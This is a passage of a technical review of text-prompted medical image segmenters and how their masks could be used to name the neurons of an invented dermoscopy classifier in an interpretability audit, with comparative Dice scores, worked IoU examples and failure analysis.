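MedSAM3 beat a U-Net, a standard segmentation network, on all four targets when given a box, even though the U-Net was trained separately for each target. MedSAM3 did far worse than the U-Net on all four when given only a word. Only the word-only columns are relevant to an audit, because somebody would have to draw the boxes.

A Dice of 0.82 with a box is also little evidence that a segmenter can recognise a mole. An ellipse fills about 79% of the smallest box around it, so if a mole were a perfect ellipse, returning the box itself as the mask would give a Dice of 2 × 0.79 / (1 + 0.79), or 0.88. Real moles are less regular, so the box would score somewhat lower.

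Xu and colleagues prompted a segmenter that had no medical training with the word "lesion" on ten sets of CT and MRI scans. Dice ranged from 0.01 for brain metastases to 0.62 for lung tumours, and was below 0.12 in seven of the ten sets. When they drew a box around one lesion in the slice as an example, Dice rose to between 0.68 and 0.84. The word may explain part of the failure, since "lesion" doesn't specify an organ. But Dice was also low, at 0.14, when Liu and colleagues used the more specific phrases "liver" and "liver tumor" on a set of abdominal CT scans.

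Xu and colleagues conclude that SAM 3 segments robustly from "concept prompts". Their definition of a concept prompt includes the example box, and the conclusion does not hold for words alone.

### What medical training changes

Jiang and colleagues prompted their model only with words in both training and testing. On ten sets of images held back from the training data, mean Dice rose from 0.54 for the original SAM 3 to 0.77 for Medical SAM3, the retrained model. On seven external sets that they did not use in development, it rose from 0.12 to 0.74. The table sorts all 17 sets by the retrained model's score and marks the external ones with an asterisk.

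| Target | Dataset | SAM 3 | Medical SAM3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retinal photographs of glaucoma patients and healthy people | PAPILA | 0.86 | 0.99 |
| Skin lesion | PH2* | 0.18 | 0.93 |
| Fetal head | HC18* | 0.24 | 0.93 |
| Fetal head | PS-FH-AOP'23 | 0.66 | 0.92 |
| Glands in tissue samples | GlaS'15 | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| Laparoscopic images | M2CAI | 0.68 | 0.88 |
| Polyp | CVC* | 0 | 0.88 |
| Polyp | ETIS* | 0 | 0.86 |
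| Fluid in the retina | Intraretinal Fluid | 0.62 | 0.85 |
| Thyroid region | SegThy | 0.57 | 0.79 |
| Placental vessels | FetoPlac | 0.57 | 0.77 |
| Retinal vessels | COph100 | 0.34 | 0.63 |
| Retinal vessels | CHASE* | 0.18 | 0.63 |
| Retinal vessels | DRIVE | 0.25 | 0.56 |
| Retinal vessels | STARE* | 0.19 | 0.54 |
| Breast cancer tissue | Breast Cancer | 0.16 | 0.44 |
| Thyroid nodule | TN3K* | 0.04 | 0.41 |

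Most of the highest-scoring targets are compact objects with a clear outline. Retinal vessels score 0.54 to 0.63, and the two lowest scores are for tumours and nodules that are hard to tell from the surrounding tissue.

The scores on the ten internal sets may be slightly too high, because Jiang and colleagues chose the final version of the model by its performance on held-out images from the same collection. The external sets don't have that problem, but they test new images more than new concepts, since fetal heads and retinal vessels appear in both groups. A good score on PH2 therefore doesn't suggest that the model would find an unfamiliar sign in the same photographs.

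The PH2 result is the most encouraging for the invented audit. Medical SAM3's masks of whole skin lesions had an IoU of 0.875 with the reference outlines, while the experts in the 2018 competition had an average IoU of 0.786 with one another. The two scores come from different images, but the audit can probably rely on this segmenter to find moles from the word "mole" (or whichever phrase works best).

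MedSAM3 did much worse with words alone, at 0.57 for skin lesions and 0.14 for polyps. It learned from far fewer images, and Liu and colleagues retrained only the detector. An experiment by Xu and colleagues suggests that it matters which parts are retrained. They adapted SAM 3 to brain metastases with 85 training cases, using the word "lesion" and an example box as the prompt. Retraining the detector alone lowered Dice slightly, from 0.77 to 0.76. Retraining the whole model raised it to 0.79, and adding small trainable modules to the image encoder raised it to 0.83. These results come from a single dataset, but they fit the idea that SAM 3's image encoder, not just its detector, needs to adapt to medical images.

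### Organs and other anatomy

The detailed results in the supplement to *VoxTell* allow a comparison of many structures under the same conditions. The developers tested all models on datasets that VoxTell had not learned from, and used the same standard terms for each. A selection of the Dice scores for SAT and VoxTell:

| Structure | SAT | VoxTell |
|---|---|---|
| Liver (CT of children) | 0.96 | 0.96 |
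| Left kidney (CT of children) | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Gallbladder (CT of children) | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Duodenum (CT of children) | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Right adrenal gland (CT of children) | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| Left cochlea (CT) | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| Heart (CT of children) | 0.90 | 0.49 |
| Bones (CT of children) | 0.09 | 0.94 |
| Vessels of the liver (CT) | 0.09 | 0.41 |
| Liver cancer (CT) | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| Brain metastases (MRI) | 0.22 | 0.48 |
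| Multiple sclerosis lesions (MRI) | 0.14 | 0.73 |

In the first six rows, the two models score nearly the same, and both score lower on smaller organs. Part of this drop comes from how Dice is calculated. If a mask is 2 pixels too far to the left, Dice is 0.98 for a square of 100 by 100 pixels but 0.6 for a square of 5 by 5 pixels. A Dice of 0.5 for an adrenal gland can mean that the mask is in the right place with a poor outline, or that it is perfect in half of the scans and absent in the rest. An auditor would need to look at the masks to know which.

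The heart and the bones don't fit this pattern. Both are large, but SAT does badly on the bones and VoxTell does badly on the heart, while the other model does well in each case. SAT can recognise bone, since it scored 0.96 or more on each hip bone in another set of scans, but it apparently lacks a mask for the collective word "bones", as the menu comparison would predict. VoxTell's low score on the heart is harder to explain. Its training data and the test data may define "heart" differently. The training data merges 158 datasets, which had conflicts over terms such as "left ventricle", which can refer to the muscular wall or to the blood-filled chamber.

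These reversals make average scores a risky basis for choosing a segmenter. Rokuss and colleagues report a mean Dice of 0.71 for VoxTell and 0.51 for SAT over the 11 datasets in the main comparison, yet an auditor who needed heart masks would have done much better with SAT. A few minutes of looking at masks for each term would reveal a failure this large.

### Lesions

Lesions are harder to segment than organs because they vary more in shape and position. Training on the right disease helps but isn't enough. SAT was trained on scans showing multiple sclerosis, yet it scored only 0.14 on those lesions, against 0.73 for VoxTell. On brain metastases, which also appear as small spots, even VoxTell reached only 0.48.

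However, size alone does not determine whether a segmenter finds a concept. VoxTell scored 0.77 on adrenal tumours, well above its score on the adrenal gland, which is only a few centimetres long. These tumours can grow much larger than the gland. But SAT, which had not been trained to segment this kind of tumour, scored almost 0 on them.

Rokuss and colleagues also tested VoxTell on two cancers missing from its training data. Dice was 0.26 for bladder cancer, on 47 scans, and 0.69 for oesophageal cancer, on a single scan. The oesophageal result is therefore very weak evidence of how well the model handles unfamiliar diseases. VoxTell did poorly on knee anatomy, which was rare in its training data. Rokuss and colleagues conclude that the text cannot make up for unfamiliar anatomy.

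Microscope images of tissue pose another problem because the same word can refer to things of very different sizes. Chen, Hou and colleagues (2025) note in *Segment Anything in Pathology Images with Natural Language* that "tumor" can mean a whole region of tissue or individual cells. Their model, PathSegmentor, therefore takes prompts that state the level, the type of object and the organ, such as tissue-level tumor in breast pathology. They trained it on part of a collection of 275,000 image-mask-label triples and held out the rest for testing.

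On held-out images from 16 datasets, PathSegmentor had an overall Dice score of 0.67, compared with 0.242 for BiomedParse. BiomedParse scored below 0.1 on three of the datasets, and it scored lower than PathSegmentor even on the two it had been trained on. The comparison favours PathSegmentor, which had been trained on other images from all 16 datasets. On an external set of colon cells, PathSegmentor's lead over BiomedParse shrank from 0.43 to 0.07, and on four external sets of cell nuclei its Dice scores ranged from 0.32 to 0.71. So a specialised segmenter that performs well on its developers' data can lose much of its advantage on images from another hospital.

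BiomedParse also did badly in tests by Rokuss and colleagues, with a mean Dice of 0.13 on three-dimensional scans. Developers of competing models ran both evaluations and may not have used the wording that suits BiomedParse best.

### Fine signs

Automated labels would save a dermatologist's time only for the ten fine signs and descriptive attributes in the invented vocabulary, and there is little evidence that segmenters can find these. Jiang and colleagues, Liu and colleagues, and Xu and colleagues all used dermoscopy images, but they tested only for the whole lesion and reported no scores for pigment network, streaks or globules. VoxTell's training data included calcifications in the heart and tiny bleeds in the brain, but its held-out tests included neither.

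Retinal vessels are perhaps the closest comparison to the thin lines of a pigment network. The original SAM 3 scored between 0.18 and 0.34 on them, and Medical SAM3 scored between 0.54 and 0.63. Liu and colleagues asked separately for arteries and veins in infrared images of the retina, and SAM 3 scored 0 with words alone and 0.22 with a box. A box helps little with a branching network because most of the area inside it is background.

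Dice is hard to interpret for thin lines. If vessels are 3 pixels wide and a segmenter finds them all but draws each one a pixel to the side, Dice is 0.67. It is also 0.67 if the segmenter draws half the vessels perfectly and misses the rest. The first error would hardly matter in an audit, because activation maps are much coarser than the image. The second could leave a network neuron without a good match.

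Retinal vessels are also an optimistic comparison for pigment networks. Every normal retina has vessels, and several public datasets include masks of them. Only some moles have a pigment network, and its lines can fade into the surrounding brown. In the 2018 competition, even models trained on masks of such structures reached an average IoU of only 0.473 (a Dice of roughly 0.64), and a general segmenter given only a phrase will probably do worse.

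The most likely failure is a mask of the whole mole. A segmenter that associates "network" only with moles in general may return the entire lesion, and do the same for "streaks" and "irregular globules". The auditor can check for this without a dermatologist by comparing the masks for different terms in the same photograph. If the masks for "streaks" and "mole" have an IoU of 0.9, the segmenter hasn't found streaks, and a neuron that responds to moles in general could be given any of these labels.

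### Descriptive attributes

An attribute such as an irregular border raises a different difficulty, which a high Dice can hide. Rokuss and colleagues used sentences from the radiology reports of 203 patients with lung tumours as prompts, for instance "spiculated carcinoma in the left upper lobe with pleural contact". VoxTell reached a Dice of 0.50, compared with 0.08 for SegVol (another text-prompted model for CT scans) and 0 for SAT. All the models had learned lung tumours, so the failures of SegVol and SAT have to do with the long prompts.

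The target in this test was the tumour, so a segmenter that ignored "spiculated" (having a spiky edge) would have produced the same mask and received the same score. The result is good evidence that VoxTell can extract the object, and perhaps its location, from a sentence, but not that it can tell a spiky tumour from a smooth one.

A second test was closer to what an audit needs, because a scan can contain several findings and the model has to pick the right one from its description. After additional training on this task, VoxTell reached a Dice of 0.28 and SAT 0.13. Even by a very lenient criterion, a Dice of at least 0.05, VoxTell's mask matched the correct finding in only 68% of cases.

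Jiang and colleagues give "irregular mass" as an example of a phrase their model should learn to interpret, but they tested it with one standard term per class and left prompts with attributes to future work. An auditor could test whether a segmenter responds to the attribute by running "mole with an irregular border" and "mole with a smooth border" on the same photographs. If both phrases return the same masks with similar scores, the adjective has no effect, and the labels for "irregular border" are just labels for "mole". If the scores differ, a dermatologist would still have to confirm that they differ in the right direction.

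### Artefacts

For rulers, ink and gel bubbles, the original SAM 3 may well be a better choice than a medically trained version. A ruler is an everyday object that looks much the same on skin as on a desk. Retraining on organs and lesions adds no information about rulers and could make the model worse at finding them. Xu and colleagues raise the general concern that retraining makes a model lose some of its earlier knowledge, but they did not test this on everyday objects.

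Jiang, Liu, Xu and their colleagues did not test their segmenters on rulers, ink marks or chest tubes, so their Dice scores don't measure how well segmenters find these objects. But the auditor can measure this without a dermatologist, and 50 photographs with a ruler and 50 without would be enough to see whether the segmenter is usable. It is less certain that segmenters can find dark corners and gel bubbles, because these have vague outlines and probably seldom appear in captions of everyday pictures.

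### The wording of the prompt

The right medical term can be the wrong prompt. Gebremedhin and colleagues wanted to cut the inner lining of the eyelid out of 2,832 photographs taken in surveys for trachoma, an infection that causes blindness. The medical name of the lining is the conjunctiva. In preliminary tests, "conjunctiva" and "everted eyelid conjunctiva" gave no masks at all. They then compared five plain descriptions on all the photographs:

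| Prompt | Photographs with a mask | Mean score | Share of the image covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| red tissue inside eye | 99.8% | 0.853 | 28.2% |
| inner surface of eyelid | over 99.9% | 0.846 | 24.0% |
| red lining inside eyelid | 98.7% | 0.737 | 26.7% |
| membrane under eyelid | 99.5% | 0.805 | 26.3% |
| inner surface of eyelid with red tissue | 99.5% | 0.873 | 29.8% |

Gebremedhin and colleagues chose the last prompt, which had the highest mean score. Its 99.5% detection rate measures only how often SAM 3 returned a mask. Every photograph showed an eyelid turned inside out, so a program that always marked the middle of the picture would have achieved 100%. They looked over the results by hand but left comparing the masks with expert outlines to future work.

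The last column suggests that the wording affects the size of a mask as well as whether one appears. The masks for "inner surface of eyelid" covered 24.0% of the image on average, and those for the chosen prompt 29.8%. Even if the smaller mask always lay entirely inside the larger one, their IoU would be only about 0.8, so at least one of the prompts produced masks that were noticeably too large or too small. Gebremedhin and colleagues judged by eye that the larger masks were more complete.

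Liu and colleagues found an even larger effect when they tested SAM 3 on two sets of microscope images in which experts had outlined the cell nuclei, so correct masks were available. With the prompt "nuclei", Dice was 0 on one set and 0.08 on the other. With "cell", a less accurate word because a nucleus is only part of a cell, Dice rose to 0.68 and 0.58.

The vocabulary therefore needs two columns, one for the clinical name that will appear in the report and one for the prompt. For "pigment network", the prompt might be "brown mesh pattern". But a plain description can also fit things that the clinical term excludes. "Brown mesh" might match crossing hairs, and "white lines" could match scratches or reflections as well as shiny white streaks. The auditor should try several phrases for each concept on a small set of photographs with expert masks, choose the one with the highest Dice score,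 and then measure that phrase's accuracy on different photographs. Choosing by the segmenter's own confidence score, as in the trachoma study, is risky because that score can be high for the wrong region.

Training can make a segmenter less dependent on wording. VoxTell's developers used a language model to write alternative names for every concept, such as "renal organ" for "kidney", and had an expert review them. They used a rephrased name three times out of four during training. When Rokuss and colleagues tested VoxTell, its accuracy stayed stable across synonyms and small spelling mistakes, while the other models often failed on some of them. An auditor can't count on the same stability for dermoscopy terms, because VoxTell learned only from three-dimensional scans.

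### Masks in the wrong place and masks for absent concepts

An empty mask is less harmful than a misplaced one, because the auditor notices that a term has no masks and can change the prompt, while a misplaced mask looks like a normal result. Liu and colleagues found that SAM 3, given the word "liver", often marked both lungs in CT scans and left out almost all of the liver. Given "lesion" and a dermoscopy image, it frequently marked the skin around the mole but not the mole itself. An audit that used these masks would label neurons that respond to healthy skin as "lesion" neurons.

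Segmenters can also return a mask for a concept that is not in the image. SAM 3's presence token is meant to prevent this. To address the same problem, VoxTell was trained with two prompts per scan for structures that were present and one for a structure that was absent, for which the correct output was an empty mask.

Dice scores are a poor measure of this error because researchers usually compute them on images that contain the target. Xu and colleagues, for example, left the 133 images of normal breasts out of their ultrasound test because those images have no lesion to outline. Every photograph in the trachoma study also contained the target tissue. In an audit, however, most photographs lack most of the signs.

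Suppose that 100 of the 2,000 invented photographs (5%) show shiny white streaks. A segmenter finds the streaks in 90 of these and returns a false mask in 10% of the other 1,900. Of its 280 masks, 190 (68%) are false. A test on only the photographs with streaks would miss these false masks and give a detection rate of 90%, perhaps with a high Dice score.

The sample for checking therefore has to include photographs without the concept, and the auditor should report the false-mask rate separately from Dice. Raising the score threshold removes some false masks but misses more real ones. For a rare sign, the benefit usually outweighs the loss. If a stricter threshold cut the correct detections from 90 to 70 and the false-mask rate from 10% to 1%, 19 of the 89 masks would be false. The best threshold will differ between concepts, so the auditor should set it separately for each term.

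### Repairing a weak concept with a few examples

If no phrase works, the auditor can add examples. The kind that takes the least work is the example box used by Xu and colleagues. A person draws a box around one instance, and the segmenter looks for similar ones in the same image. With the word "lesion" and an example box, Dice for pancreatic tumours rose from 0.04 to 0.85. But someone still has to draw a box in every image, and for streaks or a pigment network that person would have to be a dermatologist. Xu and colleagues suggest reusing one or a few example boxes for all images, which would take very little work, but they did not test this.

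Another option is to retrain the segmenter on a small number of expert masks. In the experiment described earlier, retraining on 85 cases of brain metastases raised Dice by a modest 0.06, and the model still received an example box in every slice. There is no reason to expect that 85 masks would make a segmenter that fails on "streaks" reliable.

Retraining also uses up expert masks that the auditor needs for checking. If two dermatologists label 100 photographs and the auditor uses half of them for retraining, 50 are left. A sign that occurs in 5% of photographs would then appear in two or three of them, far too few to measure accuracy. For a rare sign, the auditor should select photographs that are likely to contain it before the dermatologists begin labeling.

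Liu and colleagues tried a third approach: a general language model that accepts images (Gemini 3 Pro) inspected each mask and revised the prompt over three rounds. On breast ultrasound, Dice was 0.81, compared with 0.78 for MedSAM3 with a word and a box. They caution that the procedure depends on the quality of the underlying segmenter and helps less when its initial masks are in the wrong place.

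The table groups the results by type of concept, with anatomy and lesions listed separately because their scores differ so much. The Dice scores are for prompts without a box. "Without an expert" means that a person without medical training can check a sample of the masks and then use the rest.

| Type of concept | Best evidence | Typical Dice | Main failure | Usable without an expert? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
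| Anatomy, large organs | liver and kidneys on CT (*VoxTell*) | about 0.95 | the model doesn't know the word, as with "bones" | yes |
| Anatomy, small or thin | adrenal glands (*VoxTell*), retinal vessels (Jiang and colleagues) | 0.5 to 0.6 | missing parts and poor outlines | no |
| Lesion, familiar and clearly outlined | skin lesions and polyps (Jiang and colleagues) | about 0.9 with medical training, 0 to 0.2 without | the mask covers the surroundings instead | yes, with a medically trained model |
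| Lesion, small, faint or unfamiliar | brain metastases and bladder cancer (Rokuss and colleagues), thyroid nodules (Jiang and colleagues) | 0.3 to 0.5 | missed lesions | no |
| Fine sign | indirect, from retinal vessels | unknown, probably below 0.6 | the mask covers the whole mole | no |
| Descriptive attribute | indirect, from sentences in radiology reports (Rokuss and colleagues) | 0.5 for the tumour, unknown for the attribute | the adjective has no effect | no |
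| Artefact | none in these studies | unknown | false masks on similar objects, such as hairs for a ruler | yes, once the auditor has measured the accuracy |

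## Naming neurons by overlap with automated masks

Network Dissection labels each neuron with a single concept, based on hand-drawn masks. La Rosa and Gilpin use masks from text-prompted segmenters instead. Their labels can combine several concepts, and they describe a neuron's weaker activations as well as its strongest.

### From a word list to a compound label

The user writes a list of concepts and divides it into subsets. The segmenters that La Rosa and Gilpin used give every pixel exactly one concept from each subset, whichever fits best. If "mole" and "pigment network" were in the same subset, a brown line could be labeled as one or the other but not both. Anything missing from the list also gets the wrong label, because every pixel must get one. In a test on a bird classifier, La Rosa and Gilpin added "background" and "other" to each subset and discarded the masks for these two words.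 SAM 3 handles each phrase separately, so it doesn't have to choose between concepts, and the later steps should work with its masks too.

The software then records and enlarges each neuron's activation maps, as in Network Dissection. It uses K-Means, which groups similar numbers, to sort the activation values into five ranges, from 1 (lowest) to 5 (highest). The ranges come from *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023), in which La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco argued that labels based only on the highest activations leave out much of a neuron's behaviour. For example, a neuron might respond strongly to rulers and weakly to any straight edge, and Network Dissection would detect only the response to rulers.

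The idea of compound labels is older. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, joined concepts with AND, OR and AND NOT, partly because some neurons respond to several unrelated things that no single concept covers. A compound label for a neuron in the invented classifier could be:

((ruler OR hair) AND NOT ink mark)

In words, the neuron responds to rulers or hairs, except where there is an ink mark. OR keeps the pixels in either mask, AND keeps only those in both, and AND NOT removes the second mask's pixels from the first.

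The score of a label is again its IoU:

IoU(L, A, M) = |A ∩ θ(M, L)| / |A ∪ θ(M, L)|

Here A is the set of pixels, across all images, where the neuron's activation falls in the chosen range. M is the collection of masks, and θ(M, L) is the single mask formed by combining them according to the label L. Each activation range of each neuron gets the label with the highest IoU.

Suppose A has 1,000 pixels and the ruler masks have 800, of which 400 are in A. The IoU for "ruler" is 400 / 1,400, or 0.29. The hair masks have 300 pixels, of which 200 are in A and none are on a ruler. "Ruler OR hair" then has an IoU of 600 / 1,500, or 0.4. If ink covers 100 of the ruler pixels outside A, adding "AND NOT ink mark" raises the IoU to 600 / 1,400, or 0.43.

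The 41 terms of the invented vocabulary allow about 580,000 possible labels of up to three concepts. La Rosa and Gilpin use a beam search to avoid scoring them all. The search scores the single concepts, keeps the best five, and extends each of these with every other concept and connective. It then keeps the best five results and extends those once more. Here it would consider about 1,200 labels. On one graphics card, naming took less than two minutes per neuron for most of the networks they tested, so the 512 neurons of the invented classifier should take at most 17 hours.

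A beam search can miss the best label because it never returns to a concept that it dropped early. La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, built a search that is guaranteed to find the best label. For every unfinished label, their algorithm calculates an upper limit on the IoU that any extension could reach, and it discards the label if a better one is already certain. They compared the two searches on Broden, where masks often overlap. The labels differed for 9% of neurons in one network, 23% in another and 39% in a third. The gain in IoU was tiny (in the first network, from 0.073 to 0.077 on average where the labels differed), but most of the differing labels contained different concepts. Dermoscopy masks also overlap heavily, since the fine signs lie inside moles. With only 41 terms, the guaranteed search is probably practical for an auditor.

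Labels with the same IoU can also suggest different things about what a neuron detects. For one neuron, the beam search returned "(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room". This seems to mean that the neuron ignores ball pits in dining rooms, but none of the images showed a ball pit in a dining room, so this was untested. The guaranteed search returned "(flower AND NOT dining room) OR ball pit", which covers the same pixels without that implication. An auditor should check that an excluded concept overlaps the rest of the label in some images.

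### Agreement with human masks on everyday scenes

La Rosa and Gilpin tested their method on a scene classifier with 512 neurons in its last convolutional layer. They probed it with images from ADE20K, a collection of everyday scenes with human masks for 150 concepts. They named the neurons once with the human masks and once with masks from CAT-Seg, a segmenter prompted with the names of the same 150 concepts. Their main results table repeats the scores for range 2 in the row for range 3, so the range 3 score for CAT-Seg below comes from their appendix.

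| Activation range | Mean IoU, human masks | Mean IoU, CAT-Seg masks | Label concepts in common |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 0.219 | 0.212 | 86% |
| 2 | 0.132 | 0.130 | 91% |
| 3 | 0.102 | 0.105 | 82% |
| 4 | 0.083 | 0.090 | 70% |
| 5 (highest) | 0.070 | 0.079 | 56% |

The IoUs are nearly the same for both kinds of mask, and La Rosa and Gilpin conclude that automated masks don't noticeably reduce the quality of the labels. They also tried four other segmenters, and the mean IoU in the highest range stayed between 0.064 and 0.082.

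But similar IoUs are weak evidence that the labels are right, because each IoU measures overlap with a different set of masks. The 0.079 in the last row means the neurons' activations match CAT-Seg's masks about as well as the human ones. If a segmenter and a classifier both confused hairs with streaks, the IoU for "streaks" would be high but the label would still be wrong.

The last column is more informative because it shows how often an audit with automated masks would report the same concepts as one with human masks. The 56% in the highest range matters most to an auditor, since a neuron's strongest activations tend to go with specific objects and are the ones Network Dissection uses for naming. Much of the agreement in the lowest ranges means little. When activations there match nothing in particular, the search often returns a default label that it also gives to other neurons, so two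 methods can agree on hundreds of neurons without identifying anything.

Even on everyday objects, switching to automated masks changed 44% of the concepts a user would report for the strongest activations. Some changes came from mislabelling, as when CAT-Seg marked vertical tanks as arcade machines. La Rosa and Gilpin consider these cases easy to spot by looking at the images. Differences in granularity and gaps in the vocabulary were more common. One neuron was labelled "CD player" using human masks and "video player" using CAT-Seg masks, and it probably responds to both.

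To measure how much granularity contributed, La Rosa and Gilpin used WordNet, a database that links specific words to more general ones. They looked for a more general word that covered both differing concepts, rejected words as vague as "object", and generated new masks for the merged concepts. After three rounds, 101 of the 150 concepts remained. They sorted the remaining differences by how often the two concepts appeared together in the images that activated the neuron.

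| Relation between the differing concepts | Share of all concepts |
|---|---|
| a more general word covers both | 4% |
| together in more than 75% of the images | 8% |
| together in more than 50% | 17% |
| seldom or never together | 19% |

These shares add up to 48%, slightly more than the 44% of concepts the labels did not share. La Rosa and Gilpin count the first two rows as differences in granularity and attribute the other two to the limits of the vocabulary. For example, one neuron appeared to respond to shop windows, but ADE20K has no label for these, and both kinds of mask led to related concepts such as "trade name". When they added "shop" and "window shop" to the vocabulary and generated new masks, the new terms appeared in the neuron's label and its IoU rose.

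Confusing two media players is harmless, but a similar confusion in dermoscopy would not be. If a neuron responds to pigment network and is labeled "mole", the audit would not show that the neuron responds to a sign of melanoma. The error would look minor because every pigment network in the invented photographs lies in a mole.

Adding missing terms is also riskier in dermoscopy. La Rosa and Gilpin argue that a new term can't corrupt a label, because a concept that fits badly will lose to one that fits better. Their argument assumes that the masks for the new concept are right. If an auditor adds "streaks" and the segmenter returns the whole mole, "streaks" will have almost the same IoU as "mole", and a difference of a few pixels may make it the neuron's label.

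### A bird classifier without human masks

La Rosa and Gilpin's second test was closer to the situation in medicine. They examined a layer of 2,048 neurons in a classifier trained to tell bird species apart. They assumed no human masks were available for the bird photographs and compared three ways of naming the neurons.

One approach was to borrow the scenes and human masks of ADE20K. In the highest range, this produced labels such as "pool table", with an IoU of 0.328, and "car", with 0.22, both far above the 0.052 average for borrowed masks in that range. But the classifier was trained only on birds, so its response to a pool table has no bearing on how it recognises birds. Probing the dermoscopy classifier with ordinary clinical photographs would risk producing similarly irrelevant labels.

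One segmenter had a fixed list of everyday objects. The list included "bird" but no species or plumage colours, and "bird" appeared in every label that the raters later scored. In the highest activation range, the labels' masks covered 67% of the pixels that activated a neuron (which La Rosa and Gilpin call "activation coverage"), but the neurons activated on only 3% of the pixels in those masks ("detection accuracy"). High coverage with very low accuracy is typical of a label that is correct but much too general.

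In the paper's own method, CAT-Seg receives a list of species, colours, shapes and body parts, with everyday objects in a separate subset to identify neurons that respond to the background. Coverage fell to 19% and accuracy rose to 13%. The mean IoU was 0.077, compared with 0.029 for the fixed list.

They also recruited 100 people online to rate labels for the highest range, and excluded three who finished suspiciously fast. Raters saw the image regions that activated a neuron and scored, from 1 (none) to 5 (all), how many of the label's concepts appeared there, how many were as specific as what was visible, and how many were useful for the classifier's task.

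| Classifier | Source of the masks | Visible | Specific enough | Useful for the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenes | humans | 3.53 | 2.98 | 3.13 |
| Scenes | CAT-Seg | 3.53 | 3.19 | 3.34 |
| Birds | humans, borrowed from ADE20K | 3.17 | 3.08 | 1.51 |
| Birds | segmenter with a fixed list | 3.83 | 3.22 | 2.59 |
| Birds | CAT-Seg | 3.32 | 3.27 | 4.30 |

For the scene classifier, ratings of the two kinds of label did not differ significantly. This suggests that many of the labels that changed with the masks were about as plausible as the ones they replaced, at least to people without special training. The comparison is indirect, because the raters judged each method on different neurons.

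More worryingly, raters scored "bird" nearly as high for specificity as CAT-Seg's detailed labels, even though many of the regions showed only a head or a wing. La Rosa and Gilpin suspect that non-experts are reluctant to mark down a label that is true but too general. Someone reviewing a dermoscopy classifier's labels could be just as lenient towards the label "mole".

None of these tests used medical images, and no published study appears to have repeated them on any. Everyday scenes also suit these segmenters, so agreement in the highest range could well be below 56% for fine clinical signs.

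### How incomplete masks rename a neuron

Suppose that a neuron of the invented classifier responds to pigment network and that its chosen activation range covers 1,000 pixels. Complete masks of the pigment network cover 1,200 pixels, 600 of which overlap with the neuron's. Masks of the whole lesion, which the vocabulary calls "mole", cover 2,000 pixels, 700 of which overlap with the neuron's. Now suppose that the segmenter misses 40% of the pigment network, evenly across all its parts.

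| Mask | Pixels | Shared with the neuron | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pigment network, complete | 1,200 | 600 | 0.375 |
| Mole, complete | 2,000 | 700 | 0.304 |
| Pigment network, 40% missing | 720 | 360 | 0.265 |
| Mole, 40% missing | 1,200 | 420 | 0.236 |

The neuron gets the correct name, "pigment network", when all the masks are complete. If the network masks are incomplete but the mole masks are complete, the same neuron gets the name "mole", with an IoU of 0.304, which looks like a good match.

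The name changes because the segmenter finds one concept better than the other, not simply because it makes errors. If it missed 40% of both concepts, as in the last row, both IoUs would fall but "pigment network" would still have the higher one. Segmenters tend to find whole lesions better than the faint structures inside them, so their errors tend to replace specific names with general ones.

It is possible to work out how good the network masks must be. If a segmenter finds a fraction *r* of a concept evenly and marks nothing else, the IoU becomes

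IoU = r·I / (N + r·(C − I))

where N is the number of pixels in the neuron's region, C the number in the complete concept mask and I the number they share. In this example, "pigment network" keeps its lead over "mole" only if *r* is above 0.73. That corresponds to a Dice of 0.84 for the network masks. Medical SAM3 reached only 0.54 to 0.63 on retinal vessels, the closest available comparison. Realistic errors in the mole masks don't help much. If these had an IoU of 0.875 with the correct outlines, as Medical SAM3's did on PH2, and the only errors were missing pixels, the neuron's IoU with "mole" would still be 0.287.

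Real segmenters miss pixels unevenly. The IoU would rise from 0.375 to 0.54 if the missing 40% of the network lay entirely outside the neuron's region, and fall to 0.075 if it lay entirely inside. The second case is plausible for a neuron that responds to faint networks, because segmenters are most likely to miss those. The masks' Dice score is the same in both cases, so an auditor can't use it to judge which names are safe.

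A different overlap score would not necessarily solve the problem. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) describes two tests for such scores. One removes some of a concept's correct labels, and the other adds labels to random inputs, making the concept too broad. A good score should fall in both tests, and IoU does. But both tests start with correct labels. A score that falls when a concept is too narrow will also fall when the concept is right but its masks are incomplete.

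The ruler neuron is much less likely to be misnamed. Neuron 212 marks 300,000 pixels and has an IoU of 0.33 with the ruler masks. If the segmenter missed 40% of every ruler, the IoU would drop to 0.25, but no larger concept is close enough in size to score higher. For example, if "surrounding skin" covers half of all pixels, or 30 million, its IoU with neuron 212 can't exceed 0.01. An audit with automated masks may therefore identify a shortcut correctly but rename clinical signs "mole". The classifier would then seem to rely more on shortcuts and less on clinical signs than it does.

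Detection accuracy can help reveal a renamed neuron. With complete masks, the neuron covers 50% of the pigment network and 35% of the mole. When the segmenter misses 40% of the network, spread evenly, the neuron still covers 50% of the part it marks, because the mask and the shared area shrink together. The auditor should therefore list the best few concepts for each neuron with their detection accuracy. If a fine sign has a lower IoU than "mole" but a clearly higher detection accuracy, someone who can recognise the sign should look at the images.

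### Activation range and minimum IoU

La Rosa and Gilpin's study of the guaranteed search keeps Network Dissection's minimum IoU of 0.04. Little theory supports any particular value. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) notes that methods for naming neurons still lacked a rigorous theoretical analysis, and aims to provide one.

The cut-off also depends on the activation range. If a neuron's region covers a share *p* of all pixels and an unrelated concept covers a share *q*, their IoU by chance is pq / (p + q − pq). The highest possible IoU is the smaller share divided by the larger. The table gives both values for invented cases.

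| Neuron's region | Concept | IoU by chance | Highest possible IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% of pixels | ruler, 0.83% | 0.003 | 0.6 |
| 0.5% | mole, 20% | 0.005 | 0.025 |
| 10% | mole, 20% | 0.07 | 0.5 |
| 40% | mole, 20% | 0.15 | 0.5 |

A cut-off of 0.04 is sensible in the first row. In the second, it would reject even a neuron that responds only to moles, and in the last two, it would accept neurons that have nothing to do with moles. This effect may partly explain the relatively high IoUs in the lowest range of the scene classifier, since a region that covers much of the image will overlap with almost anything.

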